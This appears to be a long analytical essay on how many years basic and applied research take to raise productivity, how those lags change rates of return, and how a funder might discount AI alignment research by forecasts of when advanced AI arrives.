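The twenty-year figure comes from *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (Adams, 1990), which started from published research, whether or not any firm had identified it as useful. The study built stocks of academic papers and tested how well they explained productivity in US manufacturing industries from 1949 to 1983. Academic science affected an industry's productivity roughly 20 years after it appeared. The lag was about 10 years for academic technology, meaning applied fields such as engineering, and about 30 years for science that reached an industry through other industries, as when advances in chemistry reach car makers through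 better plastics.

Adams and Sveikauskas (1993), in *Academic Science, Industrial R&D, and the Growth of Inputs*, offer an explanation for why science takes so long. In their model, a firm's research is a search among uncertain projects. Each project would give the firm a random level of productivity, and it succeeds only if that level is above what the firm already has. With an exponential distribution, the chance that one project succeeds is:

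`p = e^(−(A − m) / s)`

Here A is the firm's current productivity, m is the lowest level a project can give, and s is the average amount by which projects exceed m. The chance that at least one of N projects succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose s is 1 and the firm runs ten projects a year. When A is 3 above the minimum, each project has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the firm has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success that year. Each success raises A, which makes the next one harder. Once A is 5 above the minimum, the firm's chance is only 7 per cent, and it has little reason to continue. If new science then doubles s, the chance rises to 58 per cent and research becomes worthwhile again.

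In this model, science raises the return to company research, which later raises productivity. A firm's scientists can copy a competitor almost immediately, but they must first learn new science and then use it in their research. Adams and Sveikauskas also found in their data that science affected company research before it affected output and employment. The lag for basic research therefore includes the whole lag for industrial research, and the mean lags of successive stages add up.

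The strength of this first link is uncertain. In *Science, R&D, And Invention Potential Recharge*, Adams related the research spending of 14 industries to stocks of academic science. The elasticity was 2.2 for 1961 to 1973 and 0.5 for 1974 to 1986. An estimate that unstable is a weak basis for forecasting, and the twenty-year lag comes from overlapping years of the same economy. Stocks of published papers also tend to grow smoothly, so the timing of their effects is as hard to detect as it is in farm data.

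It is also unclear what "twenty years" refers to. Alston and colleagues report that Adams estimated a depreciation rate of 9 to 13 per cent a year for basic research. If research has no effect for twenty years (a gestation lag) and its effect then declines geometrically at 11 per cent a year, half of the total effect arrives within about six years of its start, and the mean delay is about 28 years. If twenty years is instead the peak of a hump-shaped lag, some of the effect comes much earlier. A funder with a deadline would make very different decisions under these two readings.

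### From a grant to a new drug

Toole (2011), in *The Impact of Public Basic Research on Industrial Innovation*, matched NIH awards to academic laboratories from 1955 to 1996 with the drugs that later appeared in each therapeutic market. He estimated how the number of new drugs depended on the stock of public research, the industry's own research and market size. On average, 17 to 24 years passed between the public investment and a company's application to the US Food and Drug Administration for drug approval.

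Mansfield's lag for drugs was 8.8 years and ended at the first sale, which comes after the application. His lag and Toole's differ mainly in where they start. Toole's includes the years academics spent on the research and any time before the last finding the company needed, and it has no fifteen-year limit. Toole's results also indicate that public research contributes mostly at the earliest stage of drug discovery, before companies begin their own search, as we would expect from Adams and Sveikauskas's model.

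In an earlier version, Toole's dissertation (Toole 1998), new drugs appeared after an average of 17 years. SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy, reported 17 to 19 years from a later working paper. The 2011 version gives a wider range with a higher maximum, even though it measures the lag to an earlier end point, the FDA application instead of the market launch. It is reassuring that none of the three versions estimates a lag below 17 years, but all of them come from one researcher using much the same NIH records.

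The size of the effect is more doubtful than its timing. Toole's preferred elasticity is 1.8, so a 10 per cent larger stock of public research would lead to about 19 per cent more new drugs. The working paper's estimates were 2.0 to 2.4. We would expect such large figures if the NIH also directs money towards diseases where progress already looks likely. Toole points out that a 2004 study by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that market size drove drug innovation but found no evidence that publicly funded science did. Matching awards to drugs within a therapeutic market also misses research on one disease that leads to a treatment for another.

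### Public and private farm research

Mansfield's and Toole's estimates could differ partly because of their methods. Jean-Paul Chavas and Tom Cox used the same model and the same measure of output, US farm productivity over 50 years, to estimate lags for both public and private research. *Payoff Differences From Public And Private AG Research*, from the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, reports that the effect of private research peaked after 5 to 10 years and then faded. Public research had little effect at first and had its main effect after 15 to 25 years.

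Alston and colleagues list Chavas and Cox's work among the few studies that used free-form lags, which do not assume a hump or a geometric decline. Another is the 1982 study of industrial research by David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer. Chavas and Cox's estimates are therefore less likely to reflect an assumed lag shape, though free-form lags are more vulnerable to collinearity between neighbouring years of spending.

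Chavas and Cox attribute the gap to the kind of research. Food products and farm chemicals made up about two-thirds of company research, most of which was close to a product. Public research included a lot of basic work, as well as applied work on conservation, food safety and nutrition. The applied work probably had its effect sooner, so the effect of the basic work alone may well peak later than that of public research as a whole. But companies often start from results that public laboratories have already produced, which may explain part of the gap.

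### Wheat and corn, stage by stage

The histories of particular crops provide a check that doesn't depend on regressions. Alston and colleagues say that breeding a conventional variety takes 5 to 10 years, sometimes longer, and that its spread among farmers often takes another 5 to 10. By that count, a variety is most widely used 10 to 20 years after breeding starts. Their range for peak benefits is somewhat later, at 15 to 25 years.

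The age of the wheat varieties in American fields supports the later range. Weighted by the area planted, the average variety had been on the market for 32.7 years in the 1920s and 13.2 years in the 1960s. In 2003 it was 12.3 years, counting only varieties from after 1900. Adding the 5 to 10 years of breeding gives an average of 17 to 22 years between the research and its use in the field. The fall since the 1920s also shows that lags can shorten. Faster breeding may be one reason. In Mexico, Norman Borlaug grew two generations of wheat a year at sites with different climates, which cut the time to develop a variety from about ten years to five.

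Hybrid corn took longer, and its lag depends on which event counts as the start. George Shull and others began work on crossing inbred lines about ten years before Donald Jones proposed his practical method in 1918. Good seed became available in quantity only in the early 1930s, so Alston and colleagues put the development stage at 10 to 30 years. Hybrids then took 19 years to reach 80 per cent of US corn land, by 1950. The total lag is 32 years if it starts with Jones's practical method and about 42 years if it starts with Shull's work on the science behind it.

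Adoption of genetically engineered corn reached 80 per cent in 13 years, between the mid-1990s and 2008. Alston and colleagues suggest that better communications and farmers' education may have helped it spread in all states at once. Development was no faster, though. It took 10 to 20 years, and regulatory approval may have added another 5 to 10. By 2008 the whole process had taken 20 to 30 years, so faster adoption alone did not make the total lag short.

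### The estimates side by side

The table sorts the estimates by where the clock starts and then by where it stops.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company research spending | Patent | Mostly within 1 | Hall and colleagues |
| Company research spending | Farm productivity | Peak at 5–10 | Chavas and Cox |
| First order from CERN | Supplier's patent application | 5–8 | Bastianin and colleagues |
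| Last academic finding needed | First sale | Mean 7.0, none above 15 | Mansfield |
| University invention | Commercial innovation | Mean 7.2 | Gellman |
| Academic publication, applied fields | Manufacturing productivity | About 10 | Adams |
| Academic publication, science | Manufacturing productivity | About 20 | Adams |
| Academic publication, science used first by other industries | Manufacturing productivity | About 30 | Adams |
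| Start of work on a crop variety | Peak benefits | 15–25 | Alston and colleagues |
| Practical method for hybrid corn, 1918 | 80% of US corn land | 32 | Alston and colleagues |
| NIH award | New drug on the market | Mean 17 | Toole, 1998 |
| NIH award | Application to the FDA | 17–24 | Toole, 2011 |
| Vote in Congress, civilian research | National productivity | Clearest effect at 8–15 | Fieldhouse and Mertens |
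| Public spending on farm research | Farm productivity | Main effect at 15–25 | Chavas and Cox |
| Public spending on farm research | Farm productivity | Peak at 24 | Alston and colleagues, gamma lag |

Much of the disagreement between the estimates goes away when the stages they measure are added together. Suppose a team needs three years to turn a grant into a finding. By Mansfield's estimate, the first sale comes seven years after the finding. If use then spreads as fast as a wheat variety, it peaks 5 to 10 years later, or 15 to 20 years after the grant. This total mixes industries and uses Mansfield's capped figure, so it is probably too low for basic science, but it overlaps with the estimates for public farm research and is close to Adams's lag.

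Fieldhouse and Mertens's findings on appropriations fit this pattern less well. They measure the lag from the appropriation, before the government pays out the money, yet productivity responds within 8 to 15 years. Civilian appropriations fund applied research and development as well as basic research, and the applied work and development probably produce much of the early effect.

### How few estimates isolate basic research

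None of these economists isolated basic research as officially defined, meaning research done with no particular application in view. Toole comes closest, because the NIH awards in his data went to academic laboratories for what he classes as basic research, but his result covers a single industry with unusually strict regulation. Adams's distinction between science and technology is a good substitute because it compares fields further from use with fields closer to it, though it counts applied papers in chemistry or biology as science. Mansfield measured academic research of every kind. Chavas and Cox studied public budgets that mixed basic and applied work, and the wheat and corn histories describe mostly applied work.

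The evidence that basic research takes longer than applied research is stronger than the evidence on how much longer. Adams found that the lag was about ten years longer for science than for technology. Chavas and Cox found that the effects of public and private farm research peak 10 to 15 years apart. The two studies used different data and methods, so a difference of roughly a decade is a reasonable working figure.

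### Choosing a figure

The choice of lag depends first on whether the research already exists. For a published finding that a firm is ready to use, the appropriate lag is Mansfield's seven years to a first sale, or between four and ten years depending on the industry. The lag for an effect on a whole industry also includes the time the product takes to spread.

For research that has not yet been funded, the lag should be measured from the grant. The effect of company projects that are close to a product peaks after 5 to 10 years. Academic work in engineering and similar fields takes about 10 years from publication, or 12 to 15 from the grant if the research itself takes two to five. For basic science, Adams's estimate of 20 years from publication becomes 22 to 25 from the grant. If the result has to pass through another industry first, his estimate of 30 years is the better starting point.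 For drugs and other products that need a regulator's approval, the relevant estimate is Toole's 17 to 24 years.

A single lag figure is enough to compare programmes, but judging whether one will deliver by a given date requires a full set of lag weights. The closest match for basic science is the gamma lag that peaks at year 24, which implies that about 1 per cent of the benefits arrive within ten years. The closest match for academic engineering is the one that peaks at year 13, which implies about 24 per cent. Both shapes come from farm data, and the 1 per cent is the less secure figure because a small change in the early weights could multiply it several times. Analysts assessing basic science against a deadline should therefore run the calculation with both lags, using the earlier peak as the optimistic case.

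## Turning a lag into a rate of return

Lag weights and an elasticity give the effect of research as a percentage of productivity. To compare research with a road or a tax cut, a government needs that effect in dollars, adjusted for when the dollars arrive. Economists use two measures for this. The benefit-cost ratio is discounted benefits divided by discounted costs, and the internal rate of return is the discount rate at which discounted benefits equal discounted costs. The assumed lag affects both, but the internal rate of return far more.

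### From weights to dollars

The first section gave the effect of an extra dollar of research spending on productivity after n years. Dividing that effect by TFP and multiplying it by V, the value of the sector's output, gives the benefit in dollars:

`B_n = b1 × (V / K) × w_n`

Suppose a farm sector produces 50 billion dollars a year, its knowledge stock is 1 billion dollars and the elasticity of output with respect to that stock is 0.2. If output and the stock stay constant and the lag weights add up to one, an extra dollar of research returns 0.2 × 50, or 10 dollars in all. The lag only spreads those 10 dollars over time, so a year with a weight of 0.05 gets 50 cents.

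For one dollar of spending, the two measures are:

`benefit-cost ratio = sum of B_n / (1 + r)^n`

`1 = sum of B_n / (1 + i)^n`

The analyst chooses the discount rate r in the first equation and solves the second for i, the internal rate of return.

If all 10 dollars arrive in year 7, the internal rate of return is 10^(1/7) − 1, or 39 per cent. If they arrive in year 24, it is 10 per cent. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, their present value is 8.1 dollars in the first case and 4.9 in the second. Waiting 17 more years cuts the internal rate of return by three-quarters and the benefit-cost ratio by two-fifths. But the ratio depends on the discount rate, and at 10 per cent the present values are 5.1 and 1.0 dollars.

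The next table spreads the same 10 dollars over the lag profiles from the second section.

| Profile | Benefit-cost ratio at 3% | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual inventory, 15% depreciation, no gestation lag | 8.6 | None exists |
| Perpetual inventory, 15% depreciation, two-year gestation lag | 8.1 | 72% |
| Perpetual inventory, 5% depreciation, no gestation lag | 6.4 | 90% |
| Trapezoid, 35 years | 6.5 | 22% |
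| Gamma lag, peak at year 13 | 6.3 | 20% |
| Gamma lag, peak at year 24 | 4.7 | 10% |

In the first row, the research pays back 1.50 dollars in the year of the spending, so no discount rate can reduce the benefits to the one-dollar cost. The third and fourth rows have almost the same benefit-cost ratio, but their internal rates of return are 90 and 22 per cent, mostly because of a few cents of early benefits.

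### Returns to American farm research

Alston and colleagues ran their 48-state model once with actual spending and once with an extra thousand dollars in 1950, and took the difference in predicted productivity for every year to 2002. They multiplied each difference by the value of farm output and discounted the results at 3 per cent a year after inflation. An extra dollar of state spending on research and extension returned an average of 21 dollars to the state itself and 32 dollars to the whole country. The national figure ranged from 10 to 69 dollars, depending on the state. For research in the US Department of Agriculture's own laboratories, the national figure was 17.5 dollars.

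The 2008 staff paper by Alston and colleagues gives an average internal rate of return of 22.7 per cent on the national benefits, and the abstract of their 2011 article gives 9 or 10 per cent. The figure is lower because they switched to a modified internal rate of return, which the next part of this section explains. The stream of benefits is the same, and the benefit-cost ratio is still 32.

They also made a rough check that needs no lag model. They valued all the growth in farm productivity since 1949 and divided it by public spending on research and extension from 1929 to 1982, with both sums compounded to 2002. Crediting all of the growth to public research gives an average ratio of 30 across the states, and crediting half gives 15. The model's ratio of 32 is close to the 30. Since the model leaves out private research, its ratio probably includes some of the gains from that research.

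Wang and colleagues estimated a ratio of 18 for US farm research. The working paper's estimate was 23, and the ratio fell almost entirely because the published version has a lower elasticity. A ratio between 15 and 20 is therefore easier to defend than 32, and it would still make farm research an excellent investment.

### The case against the internal rate of return

Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2017) found that 93 per cent of 2,829 evaluations of farm research reported an internal rate of return, with a mean of 59.6 per cent a year. Yet growth in public spending on farm research has slowed in many countries, especially rich ones. Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2014), in *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research*, say the slowdown is what one would expect if policymakers found the reported returns implausible.

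Alston and colleagues trace part of the problem to an assumption inside the formula. Multiplying both sides of the equation for i by (1 + i)^N, where N is the final year, gives:

`sum of B_n × (1 + i)^(N−n) = (1 + i)^N`

On the left, every benefit grows at the rate i from the year it arrives until year N. That might suit a company that can reinvest its profits in equally good projects. With public research, the government pays but the benefits go to farmers and food buyers, who cannot earn 50 per cent a year on their savings.

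The modified rate, which financial economists had reinvented in the late 1950s, lets the benefits grow at an ordinary rate r instead:

`sum of B_n × (1 + r)^(N−n) = (1 + m)^N`

With r at 3 per cent, the 22.7 per cent becomes 9.9. The left side is just the benefit-cost ratio multiplied by (1 + r)^N, so the equation simplifies to:

`1 + m = (1 + r) × (benefit-cost ratio)^(1/N)`

For a ratio of 32.1 over the 52 years from 1950 to 2002, the modified rate is 1.03 × 1.069 − 1, or about 10 per cent a year. It therefore depends only on the ratio, the discount rate and the number of years.

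This makes modified rates hard to compare between studies. Rao, Hurley and Pardey, in *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D*, collected 2,627 internal rates of return with a median of 37.5 per cent. Using a 10 per cent discount rate and a 30-year period, they calculated 2,126 benefit-cost ratios with a median of 5.4 and modified rates with a median of 16.4 per cent. Their median modified rate is higher than the 9.9 per cent for the 48 states, although their median benefit-cost ratio is only a sixth as large. This is because a modified rate can't fall below the discount rate when benefits exceed costs, and they used a discount rate of 10 per cent where Alston and colleagues used 3 per cent.

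Alston and colleagues also argue that a 50 per cent return is impossible over such long periods. At that rate, one dollar grows to 638 million dollars in 50 years. By 2040, the roughly 4 billion dollars that the United States spent on public farm research in 2005 would be worth more than ten times projected world output.

This argument applies only if the benefits stay invested. A project that costs one dollar and pays 50 cents a year forever also has an internal rate of return of 50 per cent, but after 50 years it has paid out 25 dollars in total. The calculation is a reason not to read the internal rate of return as the growth rate of the original investment, but it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong.

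The better objection to the internal rate of return is that it can rank projects wrongly. In the table of lag profiles, the profile with 5 per cent depreciation has a much higher internal rate of return but a lower benefit-cost ratio than the one with 15 per cent depreciation and a two-year gestation lag. Rao and colleagues found that the two measures also rank real projects substantially differently. Griliches, who reported both measures for hybrid corn, was already sceptical of the internal rate of return.

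Some published returns measure something else and shouldn't be ranked with these figures. For example, the 140 to 210 per cent that Fieldhouse and Mertens report for federal research is a yearly gain on a stock that the government keeps replenishing.

### Do short lags inflate returns?

The truncation example in the third section shows how underestimating a lag can inflate the estimated return. A quarter of the true effect came after five years and the rest after 25, but the truncated regression placed all of it after five. Suppose the whole effect is worth 10 dollars per dollar of research spending. The true benefit-cost ratio is 5.7 and the internal rate of return is about 22 per cent. The truncated model would give a ratio of 8.6 and a return of 58 per cent, even though its total elasticity is right.

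Truncation also removes later benefits, which should lower the return, but Alston and colleagues point out that a high internal rate of return discounts those benefits so heavily that they make little difference. At 40 per cent a year, a dollar received in 25 years is worth about a fiftieth of a cent today.

This argument is strong for the internal rate of return and weaker for the benefit-cost ratio. When Alston and colleagues fitted other lags to the 48-state data, the average ratios for state research changed as follows.

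| Lag for research | Lag for extension | Benefits to the state itself | Benefits to the whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, 50 years | Same as research | 21.0 | 32.1 |
| Gamma, 20 years | Same as research | 14.8 | 36.3 |
| Trapezoid, 35 years | Same as research | 19.8 | 41.2 |
| Gamma, 50 years | Geometric, 4 years | 9.3 | 31.4 |
| Gamma, 35 years | Geometric, 4 years | 8.8 | 30.1 |
| Gamma, 20 years | Geometric, 4 years | 10.4 | 33.7 |

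Shortening the gamma lag from 50 to 20 years raised the national ratio by an eighth and lowered the state's own ratio by almost a third. When extension had a separate lag, the ratios were slightly lower with a 35-year lag than with a 50-year one, and slightly higher with a 20-year lag. In 2008 Alston and colleagues called such results mixed and said they did not yet fully understand why.

The elasticity estimates may explain part of this. Among the eight best-fitting models, moving the lag's peak from year 24 to year 17 lowered the elasticity for a state's own research from 0.32 to 0.25 and raised the elasticity for research elsewhere from 0.24 to 0.36. The shorter lag shifted credit from a state's own research to research elsewhere, which a simple truncation example leaves out. A short lag is a reason to distrust a high internal rate of return, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the benefit-cost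 ratio is also too high.

### Delay across the whole economy

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid lag weights altogether. They imagine that a country stops all R&D for one year and then resumes the same projects. It saves a year's R&D budget, which is 2.7 per cent of GDP in the United States, but reaches every later level of productivity a year late. Income per person grows by 1.8 per cent a year, so it would be about that much lower in each later year. With g for growth, r for the discount rate and x/y for the share of GDP that goes to R&D:

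`benefit-cost ratio = (g / r) / (x / y)`

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the ratio is (0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027, or 13.3, and the internal rate of return is 67 per cent.

This assumes that R&D pays off immediately. To allow for a delay of D years, Jones and Summers multiply the ratio by e^(−(r−g) × D). They subtract the growth rate g from the discount rate r because the economy that will benefit grows during the delay.

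| Delay in years | Benefit-cost ratio | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 67% |
| 3 | 11.5 | 29% |
| 6.5 | 9.6 | 20% |
| 10 | 8.1 | 16% |
| 20 | 4.9 | 11% |

Their middle estimate of 6.5 years averages delays of three years for development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research, weighted by their shares of US R&D spending (63, 20 and 17 per cent). The figure for basic research matches Adams's estimate. More cautious delays of 5, 10 and 30 years give an average of about 10 years.

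The table probably overstates how much a lag reduces the return. Jones and Summers set r − g at 5 per cent, but a discount rate (r) of 5 per cent and growth (g) of 1.8 per cent would make it 3.2 per cent. The ratio would then be 10.8 with a lag of 6.5 years and 7.0 with a lag of 20.

Other assumptions matter more than the delay. The formula credits all growth in income per person to R&D. If new ideas are useful only once companies build them into new equipment, the calculation must also include the cost of that investment, which lowers the ratio without a delay from 13.3 to between 4.0 and 5.3. The result is also an average over all R&D, but a government deciding whether to spend more needs to know the return on the next dollar.

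The 6.5-year average also needs care because it describes very little actual research. By their own figures, 83 per cent of R&D spending pays off within six years and the rest takes 20. Using three separate delays instead would hardly change the benefit-cost ratio, which would be about 10.0. But the distinction between delays matters a great deal to a funder who wants to know whether basic research will be ready in ten years.

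### What a discount rate leaves out

Discounting lowers the value of benefits that arrive later. An analyst who reduces 10 dollars in year 24 to 4.9 dollars still assumes that the benefit will arrive and that people will be able to use it. In an extreme case, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving uses a discount rate of 0.2 per cent to estimate the value of general R&D. At that rate, a 50-year lag lowers the return by only about 10 per cent, so the calculation leaves the lag out. This makes sense for productivity, because higher incomes will still be worth having in 50 years.

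Suppose instead that a result is useful only if it is ready within 15 years. Ten dollars of benefit in year 7 is still worth 8.1 dollars today at a discount rate of 3 per cent. Ten dollars of benefit in year 24 is worth nothing, but ordinary discounting would still give it a present value of 4.9 dollars at 3 per cent, or 9.5 dollars at 0.2 per cent.

A higher discount rate doesn't solve this. At 30 per cent, the late result is worth 2 cents, which is about right, but the result in year 7 falls to 1.6 dollars even though it arrives with eight years to spare. The funder needs an ordinary discount rate to account for the wait and a separate probability that the result arrives in time.

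## Discounting alignment research by the chance that it arrives in time

To combine the lag with that probability, a funder multiplies each lag weight by the chance that the deadline is still in the future when the benefit arrives:

`D = sum of w_k × S(k)`

The deadline discount D is the share of a project's value that remains after accounting for the chance that its results arrive too late. A project with a D of 0.5 keeps half its value without a deadline. S(k) is the probability that the deadline is more than k years away, and the lag weights w_k sum to one.

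Suppose a funder is certain that the deadline is more than 0 years away, and puts the chance that it is more than 1 year away at 84 per cent, 2 years at 71, 3 years at 59, 4 years at 50, 5 years at 42, 6 years at 35 and 7 years at 30. Under the fast weights from the first section, a programme is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.71, or 0.89, of what it would be worth with no deadline. Under the slow weights, the fraction is 0.50. With no deadline, the two programmes would be worth the same.

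### A constant yearly chance

Those probabilities come from a simple assumption, that the deadline is equally likely to fall in any coming year if it has not fallen already. With a constant hazard of h a year:

`S(k) = e^(−h × k)`

The median m is the time at which S is one half, so h = ln 2 / m. This makes h 17 per cent a year for a median of 4 years, 7 per cent for 10 years and 3 per cent for 24 years.

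Since e^(−hk) shrinks by the same proportion every year, the hazard works exactly like an extra discount rate. This requires that the funder doesn't know the date of the deadline and that every year carries the same risk. A higher discount rate failed in the last section because the deadline fell on a known date. A funder who discounts benefits at 3 per cent a year and whose median estimate puts the deadline 4 years away is in effect discounting at 22 per cent.

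The table applies this calculation to lags from the earlier sections and to one new lag, a gamma lag with a = 0.75 and c = 0.70, for a research agenda whose effect peaks in year 7. Company research on farm products peaks about as early. The median arrival times for advanced AI in the table cover most of the current forecasts, which come later in this section.

| Lag profile | Median of 1 year | 4 years | 10 years | 24 years |
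|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual inventory, 15% depreciation, no gestation lag | 26% | 53% | 72% | 86% |
| Perpetual inventory, 15% depreciation, two-year gestation lag | 7% | 37% | 63% | 81% |
| Gamma lag, peak at year 7 | 3% | 24% | 53% | 75% |
| Gamma lag, peak at year 13 | 0.4% | 11% | 36% | 64% |
| Gamma lag, peak at year 24 | under 0.01% | 2% | 18% | 48% |

If the median deadline is 4 years away, the slowest project needs about 23 times the potential benefit of the fastest to be equally attractive. The factor falls to 4 if the median is 10 years, and to less than 2 if it is 24 years. Research projects differ in potential benefit by more than a factor of two, so a funder who expects a late deadline can choose mostly on quality. A factor of 23 is much harder to overcome, though it would be under five if the slowest project's effect peaked at year 13 instead.

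The two-year gestation lag removes almost a third of the project's remaining value for a funder whose median timeline is 4 years, but barely matters for a funder with a long timeline.

### Benefits before the deadline, or knowledge at the deadline

D measures the benefits that people collect before the deadline, but most alignment research has a different purpose. If the deadline is the day a company trains a system that it could lose control of, the quality of the company's methods on that day matters much more than small benefits in earlier years, such as a chatbot that follows instructions better.

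The second quantity is the lag weight in the deadline year, which the table shows as a share of each profile's peak.

| Lag profile | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual inventory, 15% depreciation, no gestation lag | 44% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| Gamma lag, peak at year 7 | 86% | 89% | 46% | 18% |
| Gamma lag, peak at year 13 | 34% | 90% | 96% | 68% |
| Gamma lag, peak at year 24 | 0.2% | 9% | 45% | 87% |

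Suppose the funder knows that the deadline is 15 years away. By then, the project that peaks at year 24 will have delivered only 6 per cent of its total benefits, against 46 per cent for the one that peaks at year 13, which makes it look about eight times worse. But its knowledge will be at 45 per cent of its peak, against 96 per cent for the other, so it will be about half as useful at the deadline. Counting only the benefits collected before the deadline therefore undervalues slow alignment research when the deadline is more than a decade away and its date is fairly certain. If the deadline is five years away, the choice of measure hardly matters, because the slow project provides nothing by then under either.

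With a constant hazard, the two measures rank projects identically. The chance that the deadline falls between year k and year k + 1 is S(k) − S(k+1), which equals (1 − e^(−h)) × S(k). The expected weight at the deadline is therefore:

`sum of w_k × (S(k) − S(k+1)) = (1 − e^(−h)) × D`

The factor in front is the same for every project, so D gives the right ranking whichever quantity the funder cares about.

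That holds for projects with the same total effect. If two projects would be equally useful at their peak, the slow one compares better, because its knowledge lasts longer. With a median timeline of 4 years, the 15 per cent profile is on average at 56 per cent of its peak when the deadline arrives, and the gamma lag that peaks at year 24 is at 8 per cent. With a median of 24 years, the 15 per cent profile averages 16 per cent and the gamma lag 28 per cent, because the fast result has usually faded by then. A funder with a long timeline should therefore ask how long a method will keep working as well as how soon it will be ready.

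Knowledge in place at the deadline is the better measure when there is one decisive moment, and most arguments for urgency in alignment assume something like this. If each generation of AI systems carries its own risk of a serious accident, every year of use matters and D is the right measure. Under a constant hazard, D covers both cases, so it is a good choice for a first estimate.

### What current forecasts say, and about which event

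A funder can take S(k) from a published AI timeline, but these forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different events.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast when AI companies would have an automated coder. A company reaches this point when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

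Newer forecasts are much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

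The main reason was a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. They say the new modelling may contain errors because they published quickly.

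Other forecasts are later. In July 2026, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its strict definition, as Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2050 is about 60 per cent instead of 50.

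The wording of a survey question can move a forecast by half a century. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, asked 1,580 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2042. When it asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

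| Forecast | Event | Median | Years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 1 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | 2028 | 2 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | 2030 | 4 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 | 6 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | 16 |
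| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 | 72 |

There is evidence against both the slowest and the fastest forecasts in this table. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that forecasters with the best records on geopolitical events had underestimated progress the most. This counts against the institute's 2050 forecast, since its panel includes such forecasters. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fast forecasts rely on benchmarks. He reports that the length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

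None of the events in the table is the deadline for alignment research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the date of a capability from what he calls the Point of No Return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The Point of No Return approximates the deadline much better, but few people publish a distribution for it. Mowshowitz considers it possible, though unlikely, that humanity will pass that point in 2027. Lifland worries that humanity could lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

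The deadline for alignment research could fall before or after the forecast date for a given capability. A method for aligning a superhuman AI researcher has to be ready when the company trains that system, which happens before the forecast date. If the company can still retrain or shut down the system afterwards, there is more time. Developers could also delay the capability itself. The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and since August the project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. If a pause or new regulation is likely, S(k) should be larger than these forecasts imply.

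### Why the tail matters more than the median

Most of these sources give a single date, but two forecasts with the same median can imply very different deadline discounts. The table compares three forecasts, each with a median of about four years. In the first, the funder is certain the deadline is exactly four years away. In the second, the hazard is constant. In the third, the funder sees a 70 per cent chance that AI is on a fast path with a median of 2.5 years and a 30 per cent chance that it is on a slow path with a median of 24 years.

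| Forecast | Perpetual inventory, 15% depreciation | Gamma, peak at 7 | Gamma, peak at 13 | Gamma, peak at 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly four years | 48% | 8% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| Same chance every year | 53% | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| 70% fast path, 30% slow path | 55% | 32% | 22% | 15% |

The fast project is worth about half its full value under all three forecasts. The slowest project is worth nothing under the first forecast and about six times as much under the third as under the second. Under the third forecast, 98 per cent of its value comes from the slow path, which the funder gives less than a one-in-three chance.

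The same thing happens with longer timelines. With a constant hazard and a median of 10 years, there is a 25 per cent chance that the deadline is more than 20 years away. Those cases supply about 90 per cent of the value of the project that peaks at year 24, but only a third of the value of the project with 15 per cent depreciation. Two people with similar medians may disagree about whether basic alignment research is worth funding because they disagree about how likely AI is to take decades.

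Forecasters' own distributions have longer tails than a constant hazard would. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. According to AI Futures Project's update, he had lowered both figures from his model's 70 and nearly 90 per cent because they felt too confident. A constant hazard that matched his first figure would leave about a 10 per cent chance that the milestone came after January 2035, half the 20 per cent he left. In reply to a reader, a member of the AI Futures Project gave one reason for the long tail: computing power and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly in later years. If AI does not arrive during the current boom, its chance of arriving in each later year is lower.

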